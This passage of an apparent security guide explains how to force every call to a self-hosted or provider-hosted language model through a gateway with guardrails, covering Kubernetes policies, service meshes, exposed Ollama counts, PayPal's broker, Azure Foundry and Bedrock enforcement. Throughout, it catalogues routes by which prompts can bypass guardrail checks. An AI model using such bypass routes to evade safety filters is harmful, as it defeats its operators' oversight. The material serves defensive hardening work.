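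*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) proposes another check between the user and the application. A guardrail there can inspect what the user typed, but not the instructions or documents that the application adds before calling the model. It also misses scheduled jobs, which have no user. It can therefore only supplement a gateway in front of the model, not replace one.

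### What ANSSI, BSI and FINOS recommend

ANSSI's guide supports much of the seven-zone layout. It recommends placing an AI system in dedicated zones, so that an attacker who takes it over cannot easily move on to other systems. It also recommends documenting and approving every network flow between the AI system and other resources, and filtering, encrypting, authenticating and logging those flows. For systems hosted on the internet, the guide adds a proxy in front and two filtering areas, one facing the internet and one just before the AI system. This is similar to having a firewall on each side of the gateway.

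The guide also separates training, deployment and production, each with its own network, accounts and secrets, so a key left in a test notebook should be useless in production. The guide's filters cover malicious queries, queries with no business purpose, sensitive information in replies and details of the model itself. It also recommends limiting reply length.

Following the zone and filter recommendations separately would not rule out a bypass. Nowhere does the guide state as a general rule that every route to the model must cross the filters. It comes closest for public services on the internet, where it recommends systematic analysis of queries and a check on replies before users receive them. Elsewhere, a batch job could have a direct, encrypted and logged connection to the model that someone had duly approved, and the network recommendations would be satisfied. (The guide does recommend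 an "AI system bypass procedure", but it means a way to keep the business running without AI.)

In 2025, ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) jointly published design principles. Uniandes' catalogue entry for the publication, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, lists six: authentication and authorisation; input and output restrictions; sandboxing; monitoring, reporting and controlling; threat intelligence; and awareness. ANSSI's own summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), also mentions limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions.

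The joint principles and the earlier 2024 guide both call for identity checks, control of inputs and outputs, isolation, monitoring and human approval. They differ mainly in how specific they are. The guide specifies where to put proxies and filtering areas, and it covers training and hardware as well as the running application. The joint principles concentrate on the application and prescribe no particular technologies. They also include threat intelligence (information about current attacks), which none of the guide's 35 recommendations covers. The guide gives more practical help with drawing zones, but the joint principles are a useful reminder that a zone is only one of several controls.

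FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, addresses bypass directly. Its control *User, Application, and Model Firewalling* requires all traffic between an application and its agents to cross an agent gateway, and adds that "direct application-to-agent paths that bypass the gateway MUST be denied". Calls to models and tools must also cross gateways, with both inputs and outputs inspected. These requirements are much closer to the deletion rule than anything in ANSSI's guide. However, the control is part of FINOS's *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture*, which is still a development build.

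The FINOS architecture has three gateways, each with its own guardrails, while the seven-zone layout has one. The three handle requests to agents, calls to models and calls to tools. The agent gateway can stop a harmful request before an agent starts work on it. Having three gateways also means maintaining three sets of rules. The model zone should accept traffic only from the gateway for model calls. FINOS also calls for segmentation between agents, so that a compromised agent can't spread the damage to others. The seven-zone layout's single consumer zone lacks this segmentation, so a deployment with many agents should divide that zone.

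FINOS also places its judge differently. It lists automated evaluation by a model as a detective control in a separate evaluation layer, whereas in the seven-zone layout the guardrail consults the judge while a request waits. A judge that only evaluates stored replies needs read access to the log store but no connection from the guardrail.

### Does zero trust make zones pointless?

Zero trust is an approach to security in which being inside a company's network does not by itself give a user or machine access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST guide to the subject, states that "network location alone does not imply trust." A rule that lets the gateway reach the model because of the gateway's network address seems to violate this principle.

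By itself, a rule that admits traffic from the gateway's subnet would also admit a test program that someone forgot there. Requiring the gateway's certificate fixes this, as long as the test program can't read the certificate's private key. The connection table therefore requires an identity for every connection.

But the objection doesn't show that zones are unnecessary, because zones remove routes, while identity checks decide who may use the routes that remain. In the notation of the route map, zone rules act on $R(u,v)$ and certificates act on $K(u,v)$. The zone stops other machines from reaching the model, but it doesn't authorize the gateway to use it.

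Rose and colleagues recommend both measures. They write that resources should be reachable only through a policy enforcement point, the component that opens and closes connections, which is the gateway in this layout. They also list micro-segmentation, which puts each resource or small group of resources behind its own gateway, as one of three main approaches to zero trust. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, combines zero trust with micro-segmentation in its advice on language models.

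They also describe how, if an organisation relies mainly on identity and leaves the network open, intruders without credentials can still scan the network or flood a service with traffic. Another danger for a model server is a flaw in its login check, which any machine on an open network could try to exploit. If the server is in a separate zone, only the few machines that the firewall admits could try.

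Zero trust also affects how large a zone should be. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed security and mixes freely. The enforcement point can't apply policy to traffic within that area, so they advise keeping it as small as possible. If one zone contains both a general chatbot's model and a model trained on personnel records, someone who takes over the chatbot's server may be able to connect directly to the personnel model. Models with different users or sensitivities should therefore be in separate zones.

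The guide supports a separate management zone for similar reasons. The components that decide on access should communicate over a network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly.

Rose and colleagues say that a remote user shouldn't have to connect through the company's own network to reach a service in a public cloud. A gateway that is available only from the office network conflicts with this, because employees at home would have to connect through that network to use a hosted model. The operator can instead run the gateway in the cloud and accept connections from anywhere, with strong identity checks. The consumer zone then becomes a list of approved identities and devices, and address rules apply only from the gateway inwards.

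## Close direct routes to a model you host yourself

An organisation that hosts its own model can remove direct routes at the server program, the machine it runs on and the network around it, because it controls all three. It should first make every notebook, batch job and application call the model through the gateway, because the second step below will cut off any that still call it directly.

1. Bind the model server to an internal address. After installation, Ollama listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). If someone sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`, it listens on every IPv4 address the machine has. When the gateway runs on another machine, use the server's address in the model zone, such as 10.0.3.20.
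2. Deny all connections into and out of the model zone, over both IPv4 and IPv6. Any caller missing from the route map will then fail visibly.
3. Admit the gateway, on the one port that accepts prompts.
4. Require mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS, and normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS the caller has to prove its identity too, so the model server can insist on the gateway's certificate.
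5. Block outbound connections. A model server that can open connections can deliver replies that never reach the output check. It should load the model's weights from a local disk or, if it has to download them, from a short list of approved sources.
6. Close metrics and administration ports to everything except the monitoring system and the administrators' workstations.

### Server settings that undo these steps

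Docker, a common tool for running containers, can expose a port that the firewall seems to block. The option `-p 11434:11434` publishes Ollama's port on all the machine's addresses, and Docker forwards the traffic past `ufw`, a Linux firewall tool, so a `ufw` rule blocking the port has no effect. KIberblick recommends `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, which publishes the port only on the machine itself. Before Docker 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published this way, so older installations also need an update.

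An API key on the model server is a useful second barrier, but it may not cover every path. In vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, the key protects only web paths that begin with `/v1`. The firewall and mutual TLS have to protect the server's other paths.

A local Ollama server can also pass requests to models on Ollama's own servers, which have names ending in `:cloud`. If the machine is signed in to an Ollama account, anyone who can reach it may be able to use these models. Blocking outbound connections or setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` prevents this.

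Metrics are harder to separate than the sixth step suggests. vLLM publishes its request counts and timings on the same port that accepts prompts, so a firewall rule that lets the monitoring system read them also gives it a route to the model. Ollama's single port has the same problem. A proxy in front of the server can separate the two by allowing the gateway to use only the prompt path and the monitoring system only the metrics path. Listing the permitted paths is safer than listing the forbidden ones. Istio's *Security Best Practices* explains that a proxy and the server behind it may interpret the same path differently. Such a mismatch might let a request past a list of forbidden paths, but with a list of permitted paths it would at worst cause a request to be refused.

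Even a metrics port that cannot answer prompts is worth closing. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reported a flaw in a program that publishes statistics about graphics processors, and hundreds of exposed servers were vulnerable to it.

### A NetworkPolicy for the model zone

On Kubernetes, one short file can carry out the second, third and fifth steps. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. A node is a machine that runs pods, and a namespace is a named group of pods and other objects. A NetworkPolicy lists the connections that pods may accept or open:

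```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: model-from-gateway-only
  namespace: models
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: ai-gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
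```

| Field | What it does here |
| --- | --- |
| `apiVersion`, `kind` | Tell Kubernetes that the file describes a NetworkPolicy |
| `metadata` | Names the policy and puts it in the `models` namespace, the only one whose pods it restricts |
| `podSelector` (under `spec`) | Chooses the pods to restrict; `{}` means every pod in the namespace, including any that someone adds later |
| `policyTypes` | Turns on filtering for incoming and outgoing connections |
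| `ingress` | Lists the permitted incoming connections |
| `from` | Admits pods with the label `app: ai-gateway` in the namespace called `gateway` |
| `ports` | Limits those pods to TCP port 8000 |

The policy lists `Egress` under `policyTypes` but has no `egress` list, so the model's pods cannot open any connections. If `policyTypes` is missing, according to Kubernetes' official documentation, *Network Policies*, Kubernetes always filters incoming traffic but filters outgoing traffic only when the policy contains egress rules. Deleting the three `policyTypes` lines would therefore leave every outgoing connection open, though the file would still look strict.

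In this policy, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` belong to the same list item, so a caller has to match both. Adding a hyphen in front of `podSelector` would make them separate items, and the policy would then admit every pod in the `gateway` namespace and any pod labelled `ai-gateway` in the `models` namespace. Running `kubectl describe` on the policy shows how Kubernetes has read the file.

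Anyone who can create a pod in the `gateway` namespace can label it `app: ai-gateway` and pass it off as the gateway, so only the gateway's administrators should have that permission. Kubernetes sets the `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` label and nobody can change it, so a consumer can't relabel its namespace to get in.

Most deployments need a few more rules. If the gateway's namespace also restricts outgoing traffic, it needs a rule that allows the call to the model, because both ends have to permit a connection. The policy also blocks name lookups (DNS) and sending logs directly, so a server that sends its own logs needs a rule that allows traffic to the log store. A model too large for one machine needs a rule that allows traffic between its pods.

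### How these rules fail without an error

Kubernetes stores the policy but relies on a network plugin to enforce it. If the installed plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts the file, but the policy has no effect. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, clusters on the company's commercial platform used the Flannel plugin by default up to Kubernetes 1.29, and Flannel does not allow network policies there. An operator could detect the problem by trying a connection that the policy forbids, but not by reading the configuration.

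Even a plugin that enforces policies may take a while to apply a new one, and the Kubernetes interface doesn't show when it has finished. A pod that starts in the meantime can be briefly unprotected. Plugins also differ in whether a new policy closes connections that are already open, so a notebook with a long-lived connection to the model might keep its access. Restarting the model server after a policy change closes those connections.

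Policies are also additive. If several apply to a pod, the permitted incoming connections are the union of what they allow:

$$A(\text{pod}) = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n$$

Suppose an engineer adds a second policy to admit a notebook during an outage and forgets to remove it. The notebook can then reach the model even though the strict policy is still in place. A third policy can't take the permission away, because as of Kubernetes 1.36 a NetworkPolicy can only allow traffic, not explicitly deny it. Auditors therefore have to read every policy in the namespace together, and few people should be able to create one there.

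Pods on the host network are a more serious gap. Such a pod uses its node's network address instead of its own, and Kubernetes doesn't define how policies apply to it. In the most common implementation, the plugin can't distinguish the pod's traffic from the node's and ignores the pod when matching labels. *About network policy*, in the documentation for the Kubernetes distribution OKD, states that policy rules do not affect pods with host networking. If the model server runs this way, the policy above may not protect it at all.

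Kubernetes always allows traffic to a pod from the node it runs on, and a NetworkPolicy can't block it. A caller using the host network on the model's node can therefore probably reach the model directly. Running model servers on dedicated nodes and rejecting ordinary pods that use host networking removes most of these callers. Mutual TLS helps with any that remain.

Published node ports may combine these weaknesses. A NodePort service opens a port on the cluster's nodes and forwards whatever arrives there to a pod. The cluster may replace the caller's address with a node's address on the way, and Kubernetes does not define whether this happens before or after the policy check. If it happens before the check, and the new address belongs to the node running the model, the policy could let in an outside caller as local traffic. The model needs only a ClusterIP service, which gives it an address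 inside the cluster. Anyone checking a deployment should look for NodePort and LoadBalancer services that lead to the model, and use a firewall outside the cluster to close the nodes' ports.

### Enforcing identity with a service mesh

A service mesh is a set of proxies that carry traffic between applications and handle their certificates. It is a convenient way to require mutual TLS on Kubernetes without changing the model server. Istio, a widely used mesh, normally adds one of these proxies to each pod as a sidecar.

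By default, Istio's proxies run in permissive mode, which accepts both mutual TLS and unencrypted connections, so a caller with no certificate still gets in. The operator has to turn on strict mode, which refuses unencrypted connections. Mutual TLS then proves who the caller is, but not whether that caller may use the model, and every application in the mesh can have a valid certificate. The operator therefore also has to add an authorization policy that refuses all requests by default and admits only the gateway's identity.

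Where this check runs matters because an application can bypass its own sidecar. The two run in the same pod with very little separation, so the application may be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic, or replace the proxy. Istio's *Security Model* guarantees that all incoming TCP traffic goes through a pod's proxy, but does not guarantee this for outgoing traffic. A rule that forbids the notebook to call the model is therefore weak in the notebook's sidecar and much stronger in the model's, which a client in another pod cannot bypass.

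That guarantee has exceptions too. A setting on the model's pod can exclude chosen ports from capture, and if port 8000 is on the list, prompts reach the server without any identity check. Tetrate, which sells service-mesh software, recommends checking each pod before Kubernetes accepts it and rejecting any that lacks a sidecar or uses exclusion settings. It also recommends auditing existing pods regularly.

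Istio's newer ambient mode moves the proxy out of the pod and onto the node, where a compromised application can't control it. But the node's proxy holds the private keys of every application on that node, so taking it over exposes more than taking over one sidecar would. This is another reason to give model servers their own nodes.

A mesh and a NetworkPolicy work well together, but neither sends prompts to a guardrail. The Kubernetes documentation lists forcing internal traffic through a common gateway among the things a NetworkPolicy can't do. These controls enforce inspection only indirectly, by making the gateway the only caller allowed to reach the model.

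### Does Model Armor inspect calls made inside the cluster?

In the Google Kubernetes Engine design that Song and Wang describe, the extension that calls Model Armor is part of the external load balancer's path, not the model server.

A pod in the same cluster can usually bypass that path by calling the model through its internal service address. Kubernetes then delivers the request straight to the model's pod. Song and Wang do not discuss this case, but nothing in their layout would send such a request to Model Armor, so an operator should assume that Model Armor does not inspect it. An operator can check this by sending a harmless prompt from a test pod to the internal address and looking for a matching entry in the Model Armor log.

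The NetworkPolicy above needs a change to close this route. Google's load balancer is not a pod in the cluster, so a rule that selects pods by label won't admit it. The `from` section instead needs an `ipBlock` (a range of addresses) that covers the addresses Google's load balancers connect from. In-cluster applications must then call the gateway's address, as other clients do. The same range may also admit a second load balancer that someone sets up in front of the model without the extension, so only the administrators who manage the guardrail should have permission to create load balancers and routes to the model.

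### University Hospital Bonn

A large hospital can host its own model without Kubernetes, as the system that Nowak and colleagues built in Bonn shows. The system runs on a single server with eight graphics processors and is now a permanent service for a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. During a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists used it with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

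A doctor's browser connects from the hospital's intranet to a proxy in the ingress zone, the only zone that accepts outside connections. The proxy passes the request to Open WebUI, the chat application, which sends the prompt to vLLM. Open WebUI and vLLM share an internal Docker network with no router to any other network, so malicious code in the model's files would have no route for sending patient records to the internet.

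The system needs some outside connections, for example to look up a user in the hospital's staff directory at login. An optional egress zone handles these through proxies that can each connect only to particular private addresses. IPv4 and IPv6 firewall rules on the host filter the traffic that the containers forward, so a mistake in Docker's network settings would not by itself open a route out. If a forbidden outgoing connection becomes possible anyway, the system shuts the containers down. Automated tests cover these controls, and the monitoring detected no outside connections during the pilot.

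The design is strong on the fifth step, blocking outbound connections, because its main purpose is to keep patient data inside. Its published threat list includes malicious model weights, compromised software packages, stolen login credentials and an attacker who takes over the chat application. The design controls incoming requests by restricting access. The proxy accepts only permitted addresses, and employees must complete a course on AI before they can log in. Nowak and colleagues describe no guardrail that reads prompts or replies.

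The deletion rule therefore has nothing to delete, and the path from the browser to the model stays open. The hospital may have decided that this is acceptable for trained staff with a narrow set of tasks. To add inspection, it would have to put a gateway between the chat application and the model:

```
now:    browser -> proxy -> Open WebUI -> vLLM

added:  browser -> proxy -> Open WebUI -> gateway -> vLLM

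gateway -> guardrail -> judge
```

Open WebUI and vLLM need separate internal networks, with the gateway as the only container that carries requests between them. If the gateway were just added to the existing internal network, Open WebUI could still call vLLM directly. The custom clinical applications that the design allows for in future should also join the chat application's network, not the model's.

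The guardrail and the judge would also have to run inside the hospital, because the system blocks outside services. In the pilot, the model used all eight graphics processors, leaving none for a judge. Nowak and colleagues mention that newer, smaller models often fit on a single processor, so replacing the model with one of these could free processors for a judge.

The pilot also gives some idea of what a guardrail should check. The radiologists reported no critical errors in translation or in simplifying reports, but 3 of the 16 people who used the model to draft conclusions from findings reported at least one. A check that compares each conclusion with the findings it came from would probably help these users more than a filter for harmful language, which might also block ordinary medical text.

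### How many model servers are exposed

Outsiders can see model servers that are open to the internet, so several companies have tried to count them. The security company Rapid7 made the most recent count, scanning for open AI servers on 10 November 2026. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own internet-wide scans, and SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a longer joint project with Censys. insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, queried Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) and Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (2026) report broader counts that include other AI software.

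| Count by | Date | What "exposed" meant | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid7, reported by KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama server; Rapid7 read model lists and sent no prompts | 7,675 |
| Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini | Published September 2026 | AI endpoint reachable from the internet; 2% had an HTTP login barrier | 36,769 |
| Censys, reported by Hinton | July 2026 | Server with any AI-related software visible over IPv4 | 267,915 |
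| insecurestack | April 2026 | Host that Shodan identifies as Ollama | about 25,000 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Public Ollama host, on any port | 10,600 |
| SentinelOne and Censys | Over 293 days | Ollama host seen at any time in the period | more than 175,000 |

The Ollama figures can't show a trend because they were collected in such different ways. A count made over most of a year includes servers that were online only briefly, and it may count a server several times if its address changes. Results also vary by scanner. In September 2025, Censys found 10,600 Ollama hosts, but Cisco found only 1,139 through Shodan, so some of the later rise to 25,000 on Shodan may reflect better detection.

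The largest single-date figure is an even weaker measure of exposed models, because 113,926 of Censys's 267,915 servers ran n8n, a program for automating workflows. Even so, Censys's count rose by 63% in nine months, which is hard to dismiss. In a preview of the same annual report, Censys (2026) adds that the number of exposed servers running LiteLLM gateways nearly doubled. An intruder who takes over one of these gateways may get the credentials for every provider behind it, so the gateway's administration pages need the same protection as the model.

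Exposed servers are also not always usable. When Censys sent two harmless questions to its 10,600 hosts in 2025, about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. But Rapid7 saw signs of outside access on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, mostly in the names of models that someone had added. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that a set of 14 decoy model servers and gateways received its first malicious request within five hours of going online. Only about 6% of the addresses that contacted the decoys asked a model to generate anything. Most requests only gathered information, such as which models a server had.

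An operator can run the same kind of check on its own servers. KIberblick suggests requesting the model list from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. A timeout suggests the server is closed but doesn't prove it, because the server may still answer over IPv6, through a forgotten proxy or on another port. More than a quarter of the Ollama hosts Censys found were on ports other than the default.

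## Close direct routes to a model hosted by a provider

A company that rents a model from a provider can't put a firewall in front of the model's servers. The model endpoint normally has a public address and accepts any valid credential, wherever the request comes from. A firewall around the company's network can stop an office notebook from calling the provider, but it can't stop an employee's laptop at home, because that traffic never crosses the firewall. In the route map's notation, $R(u,v)$ is true for almost every machine on the internet, so whether an edge exists depends on who has a credential, $K(u,v)$.

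In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit alleging that a group had obtained API keys, the secret strings that identify a paying customer's software, from several customers of its Azure OpenAI service. The group allegedly used the keys to generate harmful images and sold access to others. The customers' firewalls and gateways could not have stopped the requests, which came from outside the customers' networks and carried valid keys.

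### Which control stops which caller

An operator has four main ways to close the direct route: brokered credentials, a private endpoint with public access disabled, permissions granted only to the gateway's identity, and outbound filtering. The table shows what happens when each of four callers tries to reach the provider directly with only one of these controls in place.

| Direct caller | Brokered credentials, old keys revoked | Private endpoint, public access off | Permission for the gateway only, keys disabled | Outbound filtering |
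| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application in the company's network with an old provider key | Fails | Succeeds if it can reach the private endpoint | Fails | Fails |
| Notebook in the company's network with its own cloud identity | Succeeds | Succeeds if it can reach the private endpoint | Fails, unless it inherits permission | Fails |
| Employee's laptop at home with a cloud identity | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, unless it inherits permission | Succeeds |
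| Outsider with a key stolen from an application | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Restricting permissions stops the most callers, so it is usually the control to set up first. Some providers identify callers only by key, so brokered credentials have to restrict access instead. None of the four controls helps if someone takes over the gateway.

With brokered credentials, a leaked application configuration contains at most an internal credential, which works only through the gateway. Most of the work is in the migration, in which the operator should give the gateway new provider keys, move each application over, watch the provider's usage figures until nobody uses the old keys, and then revoke them. The operator also has to limit who can create keys in the provider's console, or new ones will appear. Brokering doesn't stop programs that can call a model without a key. On the large clouds,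 a program can often do this with an identity that the cloud assigns to its machine.

A private endpoint gives a cloud service an address inside a private network. Creating one does not disable the model's public address, which keeps working until someone turns it off in a separate setting that some providers may not offer. OpenAI lets approved customers create private endpoints in their Azure networks, one for each region they use. Before relying on these, a customer should ask whether OpenAI will also reject requests that use the customer's keys over the public internet.

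Amazon's cloud, AWS, lets customers attach a policy to a private endpoint to control who may use the endpoint and which models they may call. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* explains that such a policy works only if the network forces calls through that endpoint. Organisation-wide policies apply to the organisation's own identities wherever those identities call from, but not to identities from outside accounts. If a developer on the company network signs in with a personal AWS account, only the endpoint policy can refuse the call.

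The operator has to disable keys as well as restrict permissions. If the provider still accepts keys, anyone who has one can call the model, even if their own identity lacks permission. Administrators who can grant permissions or turn keys back on can also reopen the route, so the operator should treat those rights as part of the control plane.

Outbound filtering blocks connections from the consumer zone to providers, so only the gateway can reach them. Microsoft recommends using a firewall to do this for AI workloads on its Azure cloud. Filtering is the only one of the four controls that can also stop employees from using a provider where the company has no account. The log of refused connections will probably also reveal a few applications missing from the route map. The filter should deny by default because several companies may sell the same model, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's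 Claude.

A hostname filter cannot distinguish one customer from another. All customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, use the same public hostname within a region. A filter that lets a team call that hostname also lets someone on the team call it with a personal account.

### How PayPal brokers credentials

PayPal's gateway is the most detailed published example of brokered credentials at a large company. As of September 2026, it handled about 200 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). Sasidharan and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably trace a call to the person who authorised it when applications hold the providers' keys themselves.

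Consumers of the gateway's main interface present one of three kinds of internal credential. A developer has a personal token tied to a corporate identity, and a business application has a credential tied to its entry in a register. A platform that acts for its users, such as a system that runs agents, gets a signed token that names both the user and the platform. PayPal issues this token only after the user has signed in to the platform through the company's login system, so the platform can't choose which user the token names. The token expires no later than the proof of login it is based on.

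A text request then goes through these steps (voice calls take a separate route):

1. The proxy, which PayPal built on the open-source program Envoy, waits for the whole request because the name of the model is in the body.
2. A separate control service checks the caller's credential, looks up the model, and decides whether the caller may use it.
3. The control service obtains a provider credential and checks spending and rate limits.
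4. A filter inside the proxy translates the request into the provider's format, and the proxy sends it.

A caller who asks for a forbidden model gets the same "not found" error as one who asks for a model that doesn't exist. The gateway fetches a provider credential only after the request passes the access check.

The gateway can avoid stored keys by using its own cloud identity for models on a cloud platform and a short-lived credential, limited to the calling application, for application traffic. It fetches any remaining secrets from a managed store at runtime and keeps them out of its code and fixed settings. If a provider rejects a credential, the gateway discards its cached copy.

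In PayPal's benchmark, the gateway's median overhead stayed at 4 milliseconds when the load doubled from about 1,100 to about 2,300 requests per second. But timing stopped when the simulated model began to reply, so the figure excludes all processing of the response, including the translation of streamed replies. All the simulated users also shared one credential, which the gateway could check from memory, and the load generator ran in the same cluster. Real requests may need a lookup for each new caller, and some also need a scan for sensitive data. The results are good evidence that brokering can be fast, but they don't show how long a request with a guardrail takes.

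Sasidharan and colleagues do not report blocking direct connections to vendors. They write that "governed AI traffic" now goes through one entry point, but this describes only the traffic that the gateway governs. The gateway's credentials would not stop a PayPal developer from using a personal account with a provider. Only outbound filtering or a rule on the device could do that. A company that copies this design should add an outbound filter and look for old keys.

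The gateway is a high-value target. A company can reduce the damage from a break-in by giving the gateway a separate identity with narrow permissions for each provider, and by using short-lived credentials wherever the provider supports them.

### Azure: linking a gateway does not close the direct route

Microsoft made its Azure AI Gateway generally available in November 2026. The gateway can sit in front of models on Microsoft Foundry, which hosts models on Azure. *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway* (Rios, 2026) reports that direct calls to Foundry still worked with the two linked. Rios had read Microsoft's documentation to mean that linking them would force all traffic through the gateway.

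In his deployment, an application signs in to the gateway through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The gateway then calls Foundry with a managed identity, which Azure issues to a resource so that nobody has to store a password for it. Both the gateway and Foundry have public addresses that require a login. Registering the model sets where the gateway sends requests but doesn't change access to Foundry's own address.

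Rios had seen the same behaviour with an older way of linking Foundry to Azure API Management, Microsoft's general-purpose gateway. He had also configured private networking there, and a client with the required access could still call Foundry directly. This is one engineer's experience, and his test with private networking used the older integration. The result is expected, though, because a private endpoint serves any permitted caller that can reach it.

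To close the route by identity:

1. Disable Foundry's API keys.
2. Give the gateway's managed identity permission to call the models. Rios used the role "Foundry User" on the Foundry account.
3. Remove that permission from applications and people, and give them access to the gateway instead.
4. Look for inherited permissions.

The last step is to check for inherited permissions, which are easy to miss. Azure groups resources into resource groups and resource groups into subscriptions, and a role granted at a higher level applies to everything below it. If a data science team has "Foundry User" for a whole resource group, the team keeps its access even after an administrator removes every role assigned directly on the Foundry account. Someone can also open access later by granting a broad role for an unrelated project. The check has to cover everyone who can call the model, whatever level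 their permission comes from.

To close the route by network as well, the operator gives Foundry a private endpoint, disables public access, and connects the gateway to the private network. The relevant settings on the Foundry account are:

```
disableLocalAuth: true             // accept no API keys
publicNetworkAccess: 'Disabled'    // accept no calls from the internet
```

The sample configuration in Rios's article disables keys but leaves public access enabled, because his demonstration used public addresses. Anyone who reuses it for a private deployment has to disable public access as well. The private endpoint also needs its own network rules that admit only the gateway. Without those rules, notebooks on the same network can also call the model if they still have permission.

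Disabling public access before the gateway has a private route would cut the gateway off along with everyone else. In November 2026, the gateway's private outbound connection was still in preview, so Microsoft had released it for testing but not for general use. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) also reports that private networking remained in preview after the gateway's release. Companies that don't allow preview features in production can use API Management instead, as Rios suggests, or rely on permissions until the feature leaves preview.

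According to Microsoft's documentation, the new Foundry web portal does not support complete network isolation, so people working on an isolated project have to use the classic portal, a command-line tool or code. Telling the affected teams in advance may keep someone from turning public access back on just to make the new portal work.

### Amazon Bedrock: refuse the call, or add the guardrail to it

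The controls so far are meant to keep callers from reaching the provider's address. A provider can also enforce the check itself by refusing or inspecting calls, wherever they come from. The provider's service then becomes an inspection point in the route map, and a direct call covered by the check is no longer a bypass.

Amazon Bedrock has two such mechanisms, and both use its own guardrail service, Bedrock Guardrails. With the older one, the caller names a guardrail in the request, and a permission policy checks the name with the `bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier` condition. Bedrock rejects the request if it names a guardrail other than the one the policy requires. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) states that the condition works on all Invoke and Converse calls, the two native ways to send a prompt to Bedrock.

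The condition also works in a service control policy, which applies to identities across an organisation's AWS accounts. The first statement below follows an AWS sample. The second, which is not in the sample, closes a separate endpoint.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "RefuseCallsThatNameNoGuardrail",
      "Condition": {"Null": {"bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier": "true"}},
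      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Action": ["bedrock:InvokeModel",
                 "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RefuseTheOtherEndpoint",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Action": "bedrock-mantle:CreateInference"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `Null` condition is true when a request specifies no guardrail, so the first statement denies those requests. It also covers Converse calls, because they depend on the same permissions. However, any guardrail satisfies it, including a weak one a developer created. AWS kept the sample general to suit a whole organisation, and recommends specifying particular guardrails in individual accounts' policies. Batch jobs need a different permission, `bedrock:CreateModelInvocationJob`, which the first statement does not restrict.

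The second statement is there because Bedrock has two endpoints. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* shows that Guardrails works on `bedrock-runtime` but not on `bedrock-mantle`. Both run on the same underlying system and accept requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so an application can often switch between them with few changes. AWS's *Making inference requests* explains that `bedrock-mantle` also has its own permission. A policy that restricts only `bedrock:InvokeModel` therefore leaves `bedrock-mantle` open to anyone with that other permission.

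Many companies may have this gap. AWS now recommends `bedrock-runtime` for new applications but still recommended `bedrock-mantle` in June 2026, so applications from the first half of that year could easily be using it. Some models are available only through `bedrock-mantle`. To use one of them with a guardrail, the operator can exempt the gateway's identity from the second statement and have the gateway check the text separately. The gateway can use `ApplyGuardrail`, a standalone check in Bedrock Guardrails that works with models hosted anywhere.

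A list of forbidden actions goes out of date when a provider adds a new way to call its models, a problem that a default-deny policy avoids. Converse was once a new interface, and AWS advises customers to review their policies as more appear.

Bedrock's newer mechanism lets an administrator choose a guardrail for one account or the whole organisation. Bedrock then applies it to both prompts and replies, even if the caller doesn't name a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes the feature, which became generally available in April 2026. If the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock applies all three and enforces the strictest result, so a developer can add checks but can't weaken the organisation's.

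AWS says this mechanism covers every model invocation on Bedrock. That is hard to reconcile with the missing support on `bedrock-mantle`, so operators should not rely on it there. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) gives instructions for testing with `InvokeModel`, `Converse` and the streaming version of each. An application that uses the OpenAI or Anthropic format on `bedrock-runtime` needs its own test.

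Several settings can leave gaps even for calls that the mechanism covers:

- Regions. For enforcement on a single account, the administrator has to set it up separately in every region. A caller with permission to use another region could otherwise reach a model there without the guardrail.
- Excluded models. Administrators can limit enforcement to certain models or exempt some, so each exemption belongs on the route map.
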